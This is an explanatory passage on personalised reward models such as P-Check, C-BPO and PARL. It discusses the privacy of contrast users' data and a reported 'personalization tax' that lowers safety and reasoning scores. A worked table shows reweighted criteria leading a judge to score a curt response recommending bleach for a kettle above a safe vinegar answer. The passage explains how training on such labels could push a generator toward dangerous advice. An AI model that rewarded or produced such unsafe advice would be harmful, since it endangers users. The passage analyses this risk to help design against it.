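An automatic check against the summary would probably miss a caricature, because a caricature fits the summary very well. A better check would be to show people a sample of the contrast responses written for them and ask whether they like them. If they don't, a response that the contrast user chose for a similar query would be a safer negative example. C-BPO avoids the problem by using texts that people wrote themselves, though it needs much more of their data.

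### Other people's data

When one user's data helps train a model for another, the first user may get nothing in return and may not know about it. P-Check needs each contrast user's history to write a summary, which can reveal a good deal about that person's opinions and interests. A company that copied Seo and Lee's set-up, in which GPT-4o-mini writes the summaries, would send its customers' histories to an outside provider.

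Seo and Lee treat histories and summaries as sensitive and worked only with public datasets. P-Check trained only on PRISM users and still improved the judge on Chatbot Arena and BESPOKE. This suggests that developers could take all their contrast users from a research dataset whose participants knew what they were contributing to, and use each customer's history only for that customer. The contrasts might be less relevant if the customers differ a lot from the participants.

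PARL and swap-guided learning do without real contrast users, although both still train on many people's data.

### Safety

Fitting a reward model to one person can make it worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues, who compared eight personalisation methods, took a reward model that already did well in both areas and trained it further on individual users' preferences. They report that its safety and reasoning scores on RewardBench, a standard set of tests for reward models, fell by up to 20%, though this figure does not describe all eight methods.

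The damage depended on the data. With the summaries of Reddit posts, where people mostly agree, safety and reasoning scores hardly changed. With two simulated datasets, one of them *PersonalLLM*, the model predicted users' choices better but scored clearly worse on safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues call this the "personalization tax". The model may have forgotten earlier training because the new data contained few safety questions, or the simulated users' preferences may have conflicted with that training. Real users might ask a different share of safety questions and have different preferences.

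P-Check doesn't train its judge, so the judge cannot lose what it learned earlier. But contrast examples can still lower the weight of safety, as they can with accuracy, because a competent language model gives safe advice to every user.

Take the woman with the kettle again. With a long, chatty contrast example in the pool, length and chat got all the weight between them. If length is Essential, chat is Important and safety is Optional, compare two new responses:

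| | Safe to use | Only a few lines | No cheerful chat | Equal weights | P-Check's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three curt lines recommending bleach | 1 | 9 | 9 | 19 | 15.6 |
| A friendly paragraph recommending vinegar | 9 | 5 | 6 | 20 | 11.9 |

With equal weights, the safe response scores slightly higher, but with P-Check's weights the dangerous one scores much higher. In best-of-10 selection, this would matter only if at least one of the generator's ten responses were dangerous. DPO is riskier because a generator trained on such labels could learn to write dangerous responses more often. The scores Seo and Lee report for generated text do not measure safety.

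The P-Check paper says that the method is no substitute for safety constraints and that developers should combine it with safety policies. The simplest way is to leave safety out of the personal score and use a separate check to reject dangerous responses before the personalised reward model ranks the rest. Developers can also run safety tests on the generator before and after training it on the personalised rewards, as Dong and colleagues did for reward models.
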